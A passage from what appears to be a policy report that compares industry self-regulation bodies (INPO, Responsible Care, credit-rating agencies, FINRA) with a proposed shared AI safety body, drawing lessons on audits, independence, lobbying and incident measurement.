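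The public sees none of the grades. INPO's supporters say that secrecy makes plant workers candid, but GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO* found in 1991 that the NRC had skipped about 12 public safety notices in two years because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep INPO's reports secret. The rule, summarised in ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), protects commercial information that a company gives the government voluntarily and would not normally publish. AI developers that voluntarily send test results to CAISI could probably claim similar protection.

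Rees thought INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It is hard to tell how much credit INPO deserves, because every operator belonged, leaving no outsiders to compare them with, and because the NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979. But critics doubted that the NRC was a forceful regulator. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official's complaint in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". Both bodies also missed a serious fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

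Most of INPO's members did not compete for customers. In 1979 a typical utility had a local monopoly, and state officials set its prices, usually at a level that covered the cost of safety work. It could teach a neighbouring utility what it knew about running a reactor without losing customers. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* cites this lack of competition as one reason oil companies would struggle to copy INPO, since they have more to fear from antitrust law and from exposing proprietary information.

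Later events suggest that INPO did not depend entirely on its members being monopolies. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies that competed to sell electricity. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse at those reactors and improved on some measures. However, these companies sold identical electricity from old plants, so none of them could take a competitor's customers by launching a new type of reactor sooner.

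### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade body, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in 1989. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

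The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for results. One code required the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider checked the reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

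Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether this worked. Their study, which appeared in 2000, covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. By law, the plants had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the federal government. Since some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox calculated each plant's total emissions as

E = Σ w × e

where e is the number of pounds released of each chemical and w is its toxicity weight. They based the weights on the size of spill that a company must report. The limit is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for a fairly harmless one such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

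They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with its actual emissions. This let them judge a large paint factory against other paint factories instead of against a small maker of industrial gases.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were large and well-known companies. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but this result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. That stricter test had little data, because it could use only the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look worse by comparison. The safest conclusion is that there was no sign that membership helped.

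The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut theirs faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it.

Two later studies by the same pair of economists found that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents between 1988 and 2001. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%, though a different method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per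 100 plants.

The two findings are compatible if companies worked hardest on the most visible harm. An explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, whereas few people notice a steady release from a chimney. Barnett and King's evidence from share prices is consistent with this. Before Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company cost others in the same business about 0.3% of their market value. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1%, and once Responsible Care had begun it was negligible. The programme reduced the damage from members' accidents but protected non-members just as well, so a company could benefit without joining.

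Barnett and King attribute the calmer reaction to better communication with neighbours and investors, which could have worked whether or not members became safer. If so, a shared body can make people trust an industry more without giving them much more reason to. The fall in accidents suggests that some of the extra trust was justified, but investors became calmer even though members were not cutting pollution any faster than outsiders.

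The association had an outside panel that might have noticed, the Public Advisory Panel, which it abolished in 2000. A former member who served for seven years concluded in Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics* that self-regulation could achieve some of what government regulation does, but not nearly enough.

### Adding outside certification

The academic criticism had some effect. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the association was replacing its codes with a new management system and adding outside checks. From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent auditor. King and Lenox had blamed the lack of outside checks and penalties, so the new requirement was a good test of their explanation.

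Certification made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same years. It found no statistically detectable effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

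The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked the wrong thing. They certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, but a company could have an excellent system and still set modest goals. The auditors in the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, measured chimney emissions and reported to a regulator that could close the factory. An AI auditor who confirms that a developer followed its own safety policy resembles the chemical industry's auditors more than Gujarat's.

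### Credit-rating agencies

A credit-rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The SEC gave three agencies official status in 1975, and according to Cohere's essay, there were still only three 25 years later. The SEC had approved four more in between, but mergers brought the number back to three. A new agency needed official status to attract customers, but it usually had to show that the market already relied on its ratings to get that status.

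Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. In a 2012 study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This is unusually direct evidence that the source of an evaluator's income affects its judgement.

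Mortgage securities made the problem much worse. A few banks issued most of them, so each bank was a valuable client that could take its business to another agency. The agencies also had little experience with a nationwide fall in house prices. The official inquiry into the financial crisis reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Credit ratings were public, and anyone could eventually see whether a bond had defaulted, but this evidence came too late to protect investors who had already bought the bonds. Rating agencies could also survive their mistakes, because many investment rules required their ratings.

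In 2006, Congress began to open the credit-rating market with a law that let any rating agency register if it met published conditions. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added annual SEC inspections and required federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules. About ten rating agencies now have official status, but the three largest still issue roughly 95% of ratings.

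More competition does not necessarily make credit ratings more accurate. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch, the third-largest agency, gained market share, its two larger competitors gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults. Issuers chose their agency, so the agencies competed to please them. In 2010 the Senate voted to have an independent board assign agencies to certain complex securities, which would have addressed this problem directly. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

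If SAFA accredits AI auditors, it should publish the conditions and let any qualified firm apply, which would avoid the SEC's 1975 mistake. But accrediting more auditors could make them even more lenient if developers still choose among them.

### FINRA's powers and record

FINRA, which Hassabis takes as his model, has much stronger legal powers than the other bodies. It took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange, but the law behind it dates from 1938. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to belong. FINRA can inspect them, fine them, suspend their staff or expel them, and expulsion usually puts a brokerage out of business.

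The SEC supervises almost all of FINRA's work. It approves FINRA's rules, inspects its operations and hears appeals from firms FINRA has punished. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body with the power to keep a model off the market would probably need similar supervision, and the government would need enough experts to provide it.

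About nine in ten FINRA members are small firms, with no more than 150 registered staff. They elect three members of the board, the same number as the large firms, and have their own advisory committee. This gives them more say than SAFA has offered smaller developers. But small firms had more power before the merger that created FINRA, when each member had one vote whatever its size. They gave this up in a vote that also brought every member a $35,000 payment.

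One small brokerage sued, claiming the association had misled members about how much it could pay them. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2011 because the association was immune from such claims when acting as a regulator. Hydrolevel and Indian Head, by contrast, could sue over abuses of private standards. A smaller AI developer might therefore find a body with legal powers harder to challenge in court than a voluntary one, and would depend more on the government supervisor.

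The number of brokerages has fallen from about 5,000 in 2007 to roughly 3,300. Small firms blame the cost of complying with rules, but the financial crisis and cheap online trading also drove many out. The total alone doesn't show how much FINRA contributed to the decline.

FINRA had not solved the problem of misconduct among financial advisers by 2019, but its public records allowed outsiders to measure it. That year the economists Egan, Matvos and Seru used those records to show that about 7% of advisers had a history of misconduct. Around half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found work at another firm within a year.

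FINRA and its predecessor also missed large frauds. A 2009 internal review found that, starting in 2003, they had received several credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, whose scheme cost investors billions of dollars. The SEC had also received warnings, so both layers of oversight failed.

### What the stronger bodies had in common

INPO and FINRA could both rely on a government agency with the power to punish. Responsible Care had no such agency behind it, and antitrust law limited the penalties its members could impose on one another. The rating agencies had official backing but little supervision. This was probably the worst arrangement, because investors had to use ratings that hardly anyone checked. King and Lenox conclude that industry schemes may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who have no stake in the market and know enough to judge.

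The outsiders can lose that knowledge. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing itself certify 96% of the aircraft's parts, and 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator reported undue pressure from management. If CAISI left all its testing to SAFA, it might eventually be unable to tell when SAFA was wrong.

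Companies under INPO and FINRA also could not shop for a gentler inspector. Bond issuers could, and many of them did.

INPO's former chief executive, James Ellis, thinks it helped that the institute worked on nuclear safety "and nothing else". The chemical association, by contrast, also lobbied against costly regulation. So did the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the safety standards for offshore drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that lobbying had compromised the standards. An industry representative told the commission that the standards had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate for offshore workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although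 many of the same companies worked in both.

SAFA could copy INPO by refusing to lobby, even if its founders kept lobbying separately. Supervision is harder to copy, because only a government can provide it. Insurers might apply some pressure in the meantime, but the AI insurance market is immature. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have been asking governments whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies.

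### Where the comparisons with AI break down

AI developers compete much more directly than the utilities did, but one developer's failure can still hurt the others. Barnett and King cite a study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more market value than Ford or Chrysler when one of those two recalled a vehicle. The attack on Hugging Face similarly led to calls for rules on every frontier developer, not just OpenAI. But a company can also gain from a competitor's trouble. When the government froze Anthropic's models, customers approached Cohere. Developers will act as if they share a fate only if they expect the public to blame AI in general for one company's failure.

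Rivalry also makes INPO's inspections hard for AI companies to imitate. A utility could lend an engineer to inspect another company's reactor, but an OpenAI engineer who spent a week inside Google might learn how to train a better model. Permanent staff would reduce that risk, though they would cost more and might know less about the newest methods.

Having few frontier developers should make it easier to reach an agreement and notice who breaks it, but it also makes the threat of expulsion less credible. INPO had dozens of members and could have survived losing one, whereas SAFA has only three founders. The smaller developers are more like the small brokerages, so a shared body could end up being stricter with its weakest members than with its strongest.

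AI also changes much faster than a reactor or a chemical plant. INPO inspects a plant about every two years, and much of what it learns remains useful because the reactor will run for decades. An AI developer may release several generations of models between inspections, and a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues would therefore review slow-changing matters, such as who has the authority to stop a release, at regular intervals and add checks after each new model or serious incident. INPO's experience is most relevant to the regular reviews and is of little help in working out how to test a new model quickly.

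The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. Economists could judge Responsible Care because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions in pounds. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no comparable data. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) object in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that most AI evaluations measure how a model behaves in tests, not what happens when people use it. They also point out that the United States has no standard, compulsory system for reporting AI failures, although California requires frontier developers to report critical incidents.

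Even with full reporting, serious incidents might be too rare to show whether a shared body was working. Suppose that frontier developers have an average of four independent incidents a year, but only two in the body's first year. There would be a 24% chance of two or fewer even if nothing had changed, so the drop would not show that the body had reduced the risk. Near misses are more common, so counting them would give a clearer answer sooner. SAFA's planned rules on incident reporting could require every member to count them in the same way, but non-members would have to report them too before anyone could compare the two groups as King and Lenox did.
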